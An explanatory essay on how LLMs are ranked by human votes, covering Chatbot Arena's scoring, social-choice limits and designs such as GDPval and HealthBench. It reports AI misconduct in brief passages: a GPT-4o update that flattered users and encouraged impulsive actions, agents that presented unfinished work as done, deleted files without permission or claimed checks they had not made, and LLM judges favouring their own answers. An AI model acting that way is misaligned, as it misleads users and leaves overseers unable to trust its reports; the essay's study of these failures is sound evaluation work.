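A simulation by Fradkin and colleagues had this problem. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro written instructions based on simulated users' tastes, such as a request for concise answers or tables. They predicted that the resulting answers would beat the model's ordinary ones 68% of the time. But 42% of the predicted gain came from links, which count in an answer's favour in the choice model whether or not they work. Changes in judged accuracy contributed little.

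Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Its announcement gave an Arena score of 1,417, enough for second place, but the score was for "an experimental chat version" that the public could not download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of its battles, added the public version to the site and changed its rules for developers.

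The experimental version won those votes, so its score fairly measured how much Arena's visitors liked it, but it was a mistake to treat that score as evidence about the public version, which was a different model. Fradkin and colleagues later included the public version among the ten models in their simulation, and it was the best choice for only 1.3% of combinations of user and prompt. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes how developers can also improve their chances of a high score by privately testing many versions and publishing only the best result.

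On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT. Feedback on ChatGPT had made the updated model sycophantic, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

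The update made several changes, including adding a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. It also acknowledges that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, which matches the experiments on flattery. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, its account can't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

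OpenAI's standard evaluations before the release were generally positive, and the small group of users who tried the new version in a comparison with the old one seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The users' reactions showed what they liked that day, but were poor evidence even of what they would like after a week. OpenAI promised to give more weight to testers' concerns and to add tests for flattery.

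### Measures beyond votes

Arena has offered a statistical correction for style since 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe it in *Does Style Matter?* (2024). They added four features to the ranking calculation: the length of each answer and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The corrected score estimates how often a model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting. Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

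The correction can go too far. If a model writes longer answers because it explains its reasoning, and users vote for it because the explanations help them, the correction removes part of its real advantage along with the effect of length. It also doesn't adjust for anything it doesn't measure, such as flattery. The correction is most useful for showing whether a model's position depends on style. A buyer could then read some of that model's answers and decide whether the style is worth having.

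In July 2026, Arena added a ranking that combines votes with automated fact-checking. Software extracts claims that can be verified on the web, and several verifiers check each one. By the launch, Arena had labelled more than 2 million claims from roughly 170,000 battles. By default, factual accuracy has a weight of 25% and human preference has the rest. Arena chose this weight so that neither an inaccurate model nor an accurate but unhelpful one could reach the top.

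There is no neutral way to choose the weight. Someone who wants help with a birthday poem might set it near zero, while someone with a question about medicines might want 90%. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* warns that the checking is "very pedantic" and may not match what people find most useful. The checking also covers only what an answer contains. It should catch Model B's false claim that a small dose of ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, but it would not catch the lack of a warning about headaches that need urgent care.

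For agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, Arena has largely moved away from choices between two answers. Its agent ranking, launched in June 2026, gives each session a randomly chosen main model and records what happens while the user works with it. Arena started with five measures:

- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints
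- whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out
- how quickly it recovered from an error in its commands
- whether it tried to use a tool that didn't exist

The last two don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they measure how smoothly the agent worked, not whether the result was good. The first three still come from users. A user who has spent an hour with an agent and tried its program has more evidence than a visitor comparing two answers. But a user who doesn't open the agent's spreadsheet can approve it without noticing that half the figures are missing.

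Arena revised the ranking in November 2026. The new Arena index uses four measures: task completion, praise against complaints, how well the agent takes corrections, and how reliably it runs commands. Arena now also publishes automatic scores for new models while it waits for human votes, although its research found that LLM judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than humans did.

Users' approval is especially unreliable when an agent misreports its work. Arena found that agents in some of its sessions presented incomplete work as finished, which it calls "bluffing". In October 2026, it published an Alignment Index comparing 27 models across 90,000 sessions, in which even the most advanced models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they hadn't. A user who reads only the agent's final message could easily approve such work, but anyone with the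 record of the agent's commands can look for the checks it claimed to make.

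## Combining judgements from many domains into one score

Arena puts votes on code, poems and medical questions into one calculation, which gives each model a single number. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the method in 1952. For two models with scores θ_A and θ_B, it predicts

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B))).

P(A beats B) is the probability that a voter picks A's answer, θ (theta) is a model's strength score, and e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it.

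Software searches for the scores that make the actual votes most probable. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, describe two details of Arena's version. A tie counts as half a win for each model, and one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, has a fixed score of 1,114 that anchors the rest. Arena also stretches the scores to a scale familiar from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If A wins a share *p* of its votes against B, its lead in points is

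400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

### How the mix of prompts picks the leader

Suppose model A wins 60% of coding votes and 35% of fiction votes against model B. If 70% of prompts are about coding and the rest are about fiction, A wins 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 35% = 52.5% of all votes and leads by about 17 Elo points. If only half the prompts are about coding, A wins 47.5% and trails by about 17 Elo points. The leader changes even though the models and the voters' preferences stay the same. The models tie when 60% of prompts are about coding.

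Arena's mix has shifted by more than this. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, English prompts fell from over 80% of the total in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025, while Russian prompts rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. A shift is most harmful when some models have left the site, because their scores still reflect the old mix.

The same study simulated this with four models and two types of task. Most of the early votes came from the first type and most of the later ones from the second. Retiring one model halfway through completely changed the final order of all four. The researchers chose the win rates, so the simulation shows that this can happen but not how often it does. But 205 of the 243 public models they tracked had stopped, or nearly stopped, receiving votes.

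### What a point measures

Suppose voters prefer one model's answers to another's 90% of the time in mathematics and 55% of the time in poetry. These win rates give leads of about 382 and 35 Elo points. The lead in mathematics is eleven times as large, but the difference in quality may not be. Nine voters in ten may reject an answer because of a single slip in arithmetic. In poetry, a 55% win rate could mean that readers can hardly tell the poems apart, or that 55% of them love one poem and 45% love the other. Both cases give the same 35-point lead, because a vote doesn't record how strongly the voter preferred an answer.

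Domains where voters agree dominate a pooled score. Suppose model A is better at mathematics, model B is better at poetry, and each domain supplies half the prompts. If A wins 90% of the mathematics votes and 45% of the poetry votes, it wins 67.5% overall, a lead of 127 rating points. B would overtake it only if poetry made up more than 89% of prompts. Averaging the rating differences from the two domains instead of pooling the votes would increase A's lead to about 173 points. Counting each domain as one win would make the models equal, but it would ignore the size of each win.

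A's lead correctly predicts votes, but it is a misleading measure of overall quality because its size depends on how easily voters can agree about each kind of answer.

### Testing the assumption of one score per model

Under the formula, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25), so A should beat C 69% of the time. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, using 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024.

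The predictions were least accurate for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 votes that picked a winner, compared with the 60.3% predicted from their results against other models. Between two versions of the same model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times the predicted value. This multiplier turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%. The multiplier was 1.26 for different sizes of one model and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory.

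Bakshi and colleagues suggest that closely related models give answers that differ in only a few details, so voters compare those details and tend to agree. Answers from unrelated models differ in many ways, so votes depend more on taste. The effect remained when the researchers gave each model a separate score for each of 20 topics. But the effect partly depends on how ties are counted. The figure of 1.37 leaves them out, and counting each tie as half a win, as Arena does, reduces it to 1.19.

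Correcting for all this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so the order seems more trustworthy than the gaps between scores. A laboratory that wants to know how often its new model beats the old one should look at direct votes between the two, because their scores will probably understate the difference.

### Close races and small samples

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes they could remove to change the leader. Trying every subset of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores. Removing 0.003% of the votes changed the top model on Chatbot Arena. Tamara Broderick, the senior author, told MIT News that if first place depends on two or three votes out of tens of thousands, one can't assume the leader will consistently outperform the others in use.

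This is a worst case. Removing two or three votes at random would rarely change anything, and the result mainly shows that the top two models were almost tied. But collecting more votes doesn't remove this sensitivity, as the researchers note in the abstract of a 2026 keynote on the work. Suppose A wins 50.1% of a million votes against B. Its lead is twice the standard error, yet removing just over 0.2% of the votes, all for A, would reverse it. With ten million votes, the lead would be more than six standard errors, and removing the same percentage would still reverse it. Random misclicks would not produce such a lead, but a small group of people or bots who always favour one model could.

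Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert judges and carefully constructed prompts, were notably more robust. Huang and colleagues think the judges and prompts are the likely reason. Wider gaps between the models could also contribute, since a ranking's sensitivity depends on those gaps.

Small differences also take many votes to detect in the first place. With *n* votes, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 0.5/√*n*. For a 90% chance of detecting a lead at the usual 5% significance level, the lead has to be about 3.24 standard errors. Writing δ for the distance between the true win rate and 50%, this gives

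*n* ≈ 2.63 / δ²,

the rule that Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, recommends. The table applies it to several win rates, including those from the two examples.

| True win rate of the better model | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 52.5% (A overall, with 70% coding prompts) | about 4,200 |
| 55% (poetry) | about 1,050 |
| 56% | about 730 |
| 60% (A in coding) | about 260 |
| 65% (B in fiction) | about 120 |

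Lee found that 17.6% of Arena model pairs with at least 200 votes that picked a winner had a win rate within ten percentage points of even. On BigCodeArena, where people compare code and can see it run, the share was 41%. Tests of such pairs will often be inconclusive, and Lee warns against taking this as evidence that the models are equally good. Choosing prompts more cleverly doesn't help much when small differences are spread over every kind of prompt.

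A Bradley–Terry ranking can work with fewer direct votes between two models because it also uses each model's results against other opponents. Using those results relies on the assumption that Bakshi and colleagues found only roughly true.

### Rankings by person and by language

People who want different things might rank models differently. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for 115 people who had each voted at least 25 times in an early Arena dataset, then compared each ranking with the pooled one. The average correlation was only 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores and 0.43 with Elo, a method from chess that adjusts two models' scores slightly after each vote. The paper concludes that the pooled ranking is actively misleading for most users.

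There are too few votes per user to support this. These users had an average of 59 prompts for 20 models, so each model took part in about six of a typical user's votes. If the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, even a user with perfectly average tastes would produce a ranking that correlates at only about 0.5 with the true one. Bradley–Terry scores are especially unstable with so few votes, since a model that wins its only vote gets an infinitely high score unless the software prevents it. The two methods also give very different results on the same votes, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the calculation.

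Gârbacea and colleagues' other test is more promising. They predicted each person's Elo scores from the topics and writing style of that person's prompts, with 35% less error than if they had assumed that everyone had the average ranking. But they tested this on only 18 people, and used the same 18 to choose the design of their prediction program.

A model's rank can vary widely between language families. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 Arena votes with a winner, covering 52 models and 116 languages. Grok 4 was among the top five overall but came last for Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hausa. When the researchers ranked the models separately for each language family, each of the top five moved by an average of 5 to 14 places, depending on the model.

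Some of this movement is surely real, because a model can be fluent in English and clumsy in Hausa. But several of the study's statistics make the pooled ranking look worse than it is:

- **Cancelled votes.** Moondra and colleagues report that 72% of votes cancel out, meaning that another vote on the same two models went the other way. If A beats B by 64 votes to 36, however, 72 of the 100 votes cancel, although A is clearly ahead.
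- **Gaps at the top.** They calculate that a 50-point lead, the gap between the first and fiftieth models on Arena's site in May 2026, means a win rate of 53%. On the usual scale it means 57%.
- **Tiny groups.** They ranked models for any group with at least 50 votes. Linking 52 models together takes at least 51 different pairings, so 50 votes can't establish an order for all of them. Small groups also tend to produce extreme scores, which look like strong agreement.
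- **Testing on the same votes.** They checked each group's ranking on the votes they had used to fit it, which favours rankings that fit chance patterns.

The study's main result is that five rankings together can cover over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the pooled ranking. A vote counts as covered if at least one of the five gives the winner a high enough probability. This is easier than it sounds, because any ranking and its exact reverse would together predict the winner of every vote. A fairer test would be to choose one ranking for each language in advance and check whether it predicts new votes better than the pooled ranking.

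### Why no rule meets every reasonable demand

The basic difficulty of combining conflicting preferences would remain even with better data. For example, in three equally large groups of users, programmers might rank the models A, B, C, nurses B, C, A, and novelists C, A, B. Two-thirds of users would then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. Whichever model came first, two-thirds of users would prefer the same alternative to it.

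The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this is a general problem. Suppose there are at least three models, and we want a rule that turns everybody's rankings into one overall ranking. We might reasonably ask for four things:

1. The rule works whatever rankings people have.
2. If everyone prefers A to B, the overall ranking puts A above B.
3. No single person's ranking always decides the result.
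4. The order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of C.

Arrow showed that no rule can satisfy all four demands. In the example, the obvious way to meet the fourth is to let the majority decide each pair, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Breaking the cycle requires information about the third model. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes the large literature that followed on what becomes possible when the demands are weakened.

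Bradley–Terry scores don't meet the fourth demand. When every pair of models gets the same number of votes, they produce the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by total pairwise wins. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes this equivalence, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates its effect with five people ranking colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red gets 7 pairwise wins, blue gets 6 and green gets 2, so red comes first even though three of the five people prefer blue to red.

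If we take green away, blue beats red by three votes to two. In the same way, adding a weak model to a leaderboard could change which of two strong models comes first. There is still a case for red, since nobody ranks it last, while two people rank blue last. An evaluator has to decide whether to reward broad acceptability, as the Borda count does, or being preferred by more people, as a majority vote between two options does.

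The second demand, unanimity, holds when each model has its own freely fitted score. It can fail when a program has to calculate scores from a limited set of features, as reward models do in preference-based training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents a theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that such a program can rank one option above another that every voter prefers.

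The top of a ranking can also leave out the models that a large minority prefers. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, describe six models and two imaginary populations. In the first, 60% of people rank the models from *a* to *f*, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In the second, tastes are more varied and everyone's favourite is *a*, *b* or *c*. For every pair of models, the share of people who prefer one to the other is the same in both populations, so Bradley–Terry scores put *a*, *b* and *c* at the top both times. Those three include everyone's favourite in the second population, but in the first they are the three models that 40% of people like least.

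Haghtalab and colleagues propose a standard called local stability. For the top three places, it requires that no more than a third of users prefer any one excluded model to all three. The ranking for the first population fails because 40% of users prefer *f*. The researchers' method finds rankings that come close to the standard, but it needs several comparisons from each user. In the early dataset that Gârbacea and colleagues used, only 115 of 13,383 users had voted at least 25 times. The method is proven only to keep the share of dissatisfied users within about 16 times the permitted share, which rules out nothing for a top ten, but it did much better in experiments based on Arena votes.

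Despite Arrow's theorem, a rule for pooling rankings can give sensible results without conflict if people mostly agree. Bakshi and colleagues found that statistical models that allow circular preferences predicted new Arena votes almost no better than models that don't, so circles seem to be rare or small in the pooled data. Measuring how strongly people prefer each answer could also avoid the theorem's limits, but it would require comparing a mathematician's annoyance at a wrong answer with a reader's delight in a poem.

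### Private testing and uneven sampling

Even a sensible rule gives misleading results if developers can choose which scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined about 2 million Arena votes and found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of their models. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If a developer publishes only the highest score, that score will tend to be too high, because the highest of many scores is partly due to luck.

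The researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. In one place, the study reports a simulated gain from private testing of about 100 points with 10 versions, and in another, a gain of about 50 points with 20 versions.

Arena replied that these simulated gains depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. It argued that choosing a version that really is better isn't a bias, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. Arena's analysis found that luck added about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks as new votes arrive. This is plausible, because a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best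 of 50 identical models would on average score about 14 points too high.

Arena also pointed out that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error. They did, but a developer who picks the higher score benefits from that error. Even 11 points could move a model several places in the ranking where scores are close. Arena said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score "provisional" until it had collected 2,000 new votes.

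The two sides also disagreed about access. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that on some days a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of votes, while the highest figure for the smaller company Reka was 3.3%. Arena answered that it deliberately shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, and that any company may test privately if there is capacity. Uneven sampling doesn't by itself bias Bradley–Terry scores, provided that a single score describes each model well, but it gives some developers more prompts to learn from. The study estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data.

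Arena objected that the study put the share of open models, which developers let others download, at 8.8% when it was actually 40.9%. The published version gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models whose weights alone are public, a total of 38.6%, so the dispute is largely about which models count as open.

Prompts from Arena could be valuable for training. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a small model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate against a rival model rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site. Its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. Arena noted that an LLM judge, not human voters, had graded the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how far the model would have risen on the leaderboard. Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose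 models compete on Arena.

### What a single score answers

The best defence of a pooled score is that it has a clear meaning. It estimates how often a randomly chosen voter with a randomly chosen prompt would prefer each model's answer. A company that has to offer all its customers the same model needs to know something like this. If 70% of its customers' prompts are about coding and 30% are about fiction, A's overall win rate of 52.5% is the right figure to use, even though B writes better fiction.

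The defence works only for companies whose customers and prompts resemble Arena's. Others would have to weight the votes to match their own customers, or use a ranking for a single domain. The defence also doesn't justify the common habit of calling the top model "the best" without saying for what purpose. A novelist who chooses A because it leads overall will get a model that loses 65% of fiction votes.

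Separate rankings for each domain would be more useful to the novelist, but each would be based on fewer votes. The public dataset that Moondra and colleagues used has about 67 votes with a winner for each pair of models. By Lee's rule, that many direct votes can detect a true win rate of 70%, but not 60%. Splitting them equally between ten domains would leave six or seven votes per pair in each domain.

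## Trials of better designed human evaluation

Several recent studies have tried changing who judges, what question they answer, or how their answers become a score. Such changes are needed when voters miss an error or have their own idea of "better", because separate rankings can't correct those votes.

### Representative samples and separate questions

Voting sites rely on self-selected visitors and record only a single vote on each pair of answers. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) built HUMAINE to fix both problems and describe it in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. All three work for Prolific, which supplies survey participants and would gain if evaluators decided they needed recruited samples.

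The researchers recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States by age, ethnicity and politics, and weighted the results to match census data. Participants chose a topic and sent each message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, they picked a model or called a tie on five questions:

- which did the task and reasoned better
- which communicated in a better style
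- which adapted more smoothly to the conversation
- which did better on trust, ethics and safety
- which was the overall winner

This produced about 24,000 comparisons of 28 models. The topics differed from Arena's. A language model classified 71.5% of the conversations as information seeking and only 2.4% as technical assistance. Health was the most common subject, at 12.9%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. The ranks of many other models depended on the judges' age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain.

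Some of this movement must be due to chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But each group had between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so chance should have affected the rankings by age, ethnicity and politics about equally. The extra movement between age groups is therefore probably real, while the shifts for the other two could be largely noise.

Participants called a tie on trust and safety in 65% of comparisons, but called an overall tie in only 10%. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become equally safe, or that ordinary conversations make safety hard to judge. They lean towards the second explanation, which is plausible because a model rarely has the chance to do anything dangerous in a conversation about football, for example. A tie could also mean that one answer was less safe and the participant didn't notice.

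Evaluators could separate these explanations by taking a sample of conversations and planting a dangerous error in one of the two answers in each. If the tie rate stayed near 65%, people would be missing real differences. If it fell sharply, most ordinary ties would probably mean that the answers differed little. A simpler step would be to replace the tie button with three buttons labelled "equally good", "I can't tell" and "it didn't come up".

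People called a tie on trust in 65% of comparisons but an overall tie in only 10%, so in at least 55% of comparisons they chose an overall winner despite seeing no difference in trust. Participants aged 18 to 34 called a tie on task performance 32% of the time and an overall tie 9.7% of the time, so in at least 22% of their comparisons they preferred one of two models that they thought equally good at the task. Style may have decided many of these votes, because only 17% to 20% of comparisons were ties on style.

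Asking separate questions about a model's qualities helps only if people judge those qualities separately. In a pilot study, 514 Americans rated models on 30 qualities, and their ratings for different qualities rose and fell together, though trust was somewhat distinct from the rest. The estimated correlation between task effectiveness and reasoning was 1.006, above the possible maximum of 1, so the researchers merged the qualities into the four specific questions above. The overlap in ratings may be the same halo effect that appeared when crowdworkers marked errors.

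HUMAINE is better evidence than Arena of what the British and American public likes. But its judges were still lay people, paid £9 an hour to hold a conversation they might not otherwise have had, and their votes can't establish whether the health advice they received was correct.

### Professionals judging work in their own field

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses judges who do the job in question. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience were recruited to create 1,320 tasks from their own work, covering 44 occupations. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other members of the same occupation compared unlabelled work by models and by a human expert. Each comparison took over an hour on average, whereas the crowdworkers in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* typically spent less than three minutes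 on a pair of answers.

In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying against the human expert 47.6% of the time. It was strongest on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy, so professionals reward presentation as well as correctness. A prompt that made GPT-5 check its content and formatting raised its win rate by five percentage points. Layout is part of the job in a client presentation, but a buyer who mainly needs correct figures would want a separate score for accuracy.

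The judges could sometimes guess which company's model had written the text they were reading. OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally gave its own name.

Two professionals agreed 70.8% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. This figure isn't corrected for chance agreement, which is high when one side nearly always wins. GPT-4o beat the human expert on only 12.5% of tasks. Ignoring ties, two judges choosing independently at that rate would agree 0.875² + 0.125² = 78% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for the weakest models and attribute this to those models' work being easier to tell from a human's, but chance agreement could account for part of the pattern.

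A win rate also counts every loss the same. When other professionals reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they classed about 29% of its work as bad or catastrophic. This included the roughly 3% they classed as catastrophic, a category that covered failures such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In 23% of ratings, they thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's after all. Most of the rest was usable but weaker. An employer deciding whether to rely on a model needs these figures as much as the win rate.

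Scores have since risen a lot. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives rates of wins or ties of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates look more impressive than they are because they include ties. Two equally skilled people who tied a fifth of the time would each score 60%. Higher rates also leave less room to separate the best models, and Patwardhan and colleagues suggest eventually comparing models' work with a stronger model's instead of a human's. EconoTimes (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra included no GDPval score.

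Two weaknesses of the design remain. GDPval prompts contain everything the model needs, while real clients leave things out. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length. The design is also very expensive. Three attempts at each of 220 tasks, with three judges per attempt, make 1,980 comparisons per model, or about 2,000 hours of professional time if the judges make each comparison separately.

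### Written criteria for each question

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, makes "better" less vague by having physicians write down what a good answer to each question contains. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) notes that some criteria carry negative points, so an answer that approves taking ibuprofen with warfarin can lose points even if it also lists safer painkillers. A language model, GPT-4.1, grades each answer against the criteria.

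Physicians often disagree about those decisions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so two of them would agree about 65% of the time by chance, and kappa is roughly 0.37. The physicians in Philipp and colleagues' study reached 0.612, but they could see a reference answer, and the questions had narrower answers.

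The odds that physicians disagreed were about 2.5 times as high when a prompt was ambiguous or lacked important details. Real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that filling in the missing details could raise agreement, but the gain would probably be small, since such gaps explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Filling them in could also make the benchmark worse, because patients do leave out details, and a benchmark with only complete prompts can't test whether a model asks for them. The physicians disagreed most often on criteria about seeking more context, in 30% of cases.

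Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points, so the disagreement did not come from a few outliers. But no physician judged the same case twice, so the data don't show how much of the disagreement was random.

The people who write the criteria decide what counts as quality. In HealthBench they are physicians, so even if patients want shorter or kinder answers, those qualities earn points only if a physician thought to include them. Physicians have a smaller role in other medical benchmarks. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026), eight trained annotators corrected the criteria, and a physician helped check that the cases were realistic. *EvidenceAgentBench* uses criteria that one researcher drafted alone and that physicians have yet to review. A score of 70% could therefore reflect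 the standards of a group of doctors or of a single researcher.

Checklists can also favour long answers, because every extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion. *ClinConsensus* has 30 criteria for each of its 2,500 Chinese cases, and an answer that meets them all could be longer than a worried patient wants to read. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that HealthBench's successor, HealthBench Professional, adjusts scores for length and uses criteria that physicians wrote for each of its 525 conversations with clinicians. Like Arena's style correction, this adjustment could penalise a model whose extra sentences were useful.

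### LLM judges checked against people

Few evaluators can pay for 2,000 hours of professional time whenever a new model comes out, so many use an LLM judge and check it against people on a smaller sample. MedHELM, which is included in the table, uses a panel of LLM judges to score models on 121 clinical tasks.

| What the judges assessed | Agreement between experts | Agreement between LLM judge and experts |
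|---|---|---|
| Professional work (GDPval) | 70.8% | 65.7% |
| Health conversations (HealthBench) | 55% to 75% | 55% to 75% |
| Clinical tasks (MedHELM) | Intraclass correlation 0.43 | Intraclass correlation 0.47 |
| German clinical answers (Philipp and colleagues) | Kappa 0.709, one physician against the other nine | Kappa 0.694, best judge against all ten |

Agreement with experts measures an LLM judge's accuracy only if the experts are right, so it is not enough to conclude that LLM judges are now about as good as experts. People often want a better method because they doubt human judgement, and checking that method against human judgement is then circular.

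Suppose the worse answer sounds more confident on a fifth of prompts, and people choose the better answer on only 30% of these misleading prompts but on 90% of the rest. One LLM judge always chooses the better answer. Another chooses the worse answer on every misleading prompt and the better answer on all the others. The perfect judge agrees with a person's vote 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time, and the flawed judge agrees 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86% of the time. An evaluator who picked the judge with the highest agreement would therefore pick the one that is wrong on a fifth of prompts. Two people would agree with each other about 77% of the time, so both judges would appear to match human performance. If people's errors were random, the perfect judge would have the highest agreement.

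Philipp and colleagues reduced the problem by using the majority view of ten physicians, and they also looked for faults that an average would hide. Five of their nine LLM judges graded their own answers along with others. Four of the five scored their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points higher than judges from other model families did. The GDPval researchers similarly found that their GPT-5-based grader agreed less with the professionals on work by OpenAI's stronger models. A ranking of rival models therefore needs a judge unrelated to any of them, or several judges from different model families.

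Adding judges barely improved accuracy in the German study. The best panel of five had a kappa of 0.695, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone, perhaps because the other four judges were weaker or made the same mistakes. Gemini 3 Flash never abstained, even on the hardest questions, where the physicians abstained most.

In 2025, Calderon and colleagues proposed a formal test of whether a model may replace human annotators. It leaves out each annotator in turn and compares how well that person and the model match the remaining annotators. The model wins a comparison if it does at least as well as the person, after a small allowance for being cheaper, and a statistical test shows that the result is unlikely to be luck. It may replace the annotators if it wins at least half of these comparisons. This is stricter than noting that 0.694 is close to 0.709, since overlapping margins of error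 don't establish that two judges are equally good. However, the test still treats the annotators as the standard, so the flawed judge in the example above would pass it easily.

The sample also has to be large enough. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to judge work on GDPval tasks, and the model agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons (72%). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 84%, so the model could be nearly useless as a judge or could match the experts.

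Evaluators need some items with answers that don't depend on the judges' opinions. They can plant errors, run code, or ask specialists to re-examine cases where the model and the annotators disagree. If an LLM judge catches planted errors that people miss, it deserves more trust than its agreement score suggests.

### A procedure for a new domain

Suppose a charity that advises tenants wants to choose between two models for answering questions about deposits, repairs and evictions. It could proceed as follows.

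1. **State the construct.** The charity might decide that a good answer is legally correct where the tenant lives and leaves the tenant knowing what to do next. These are different qualities, so it needs a score for each.
2. **Choose the judges.** Housing lawyers can mark correctness against a list of points that they write before seeing any answers. They should also say how serious each error is. Tenants can read the same answers and explain what they would do next. Both groups need a way to say that they can't tell.
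3. **Repeat some items.** Each lawyer marks about 30 answers a second time a few weeks later, and all the lawyers mark one shared batch. If individual lawyers change their own verdicts, the charity needs more of them or clearer instructions. If they stick to their verdicts but differ from each other, they should settle the point of law first.
4. **Vary the style.** Somebody rewrites a sample of answers in a confident and a hesitant tone, or at two lengths, without changing the legal content. Each lawyer sees only one version, and the marks for correctness should be the same. The charity also plants a few wrong deadlines and counts how many the lawyers catch.
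5. **Check against a criterion.** Old cases that turned on a clear point of law, and that a tribunal has since decided, can show whether the lawyers' marks follow the law. If the charity later wants an LLM judge to do the marking, it should test that judge on these cases and the planted errors, as well as on agreement with the lawyers.
6. **Report by domain.** The charity publishes separate results for deposits, repairs and evictions, with the number of judgements, the ties, the margin of error and a description of the judges. It may find that one model is excellent on deposits but gets eviction deadlines wrong. It could then use that model for deposits and send tenants facing eviction to a person.
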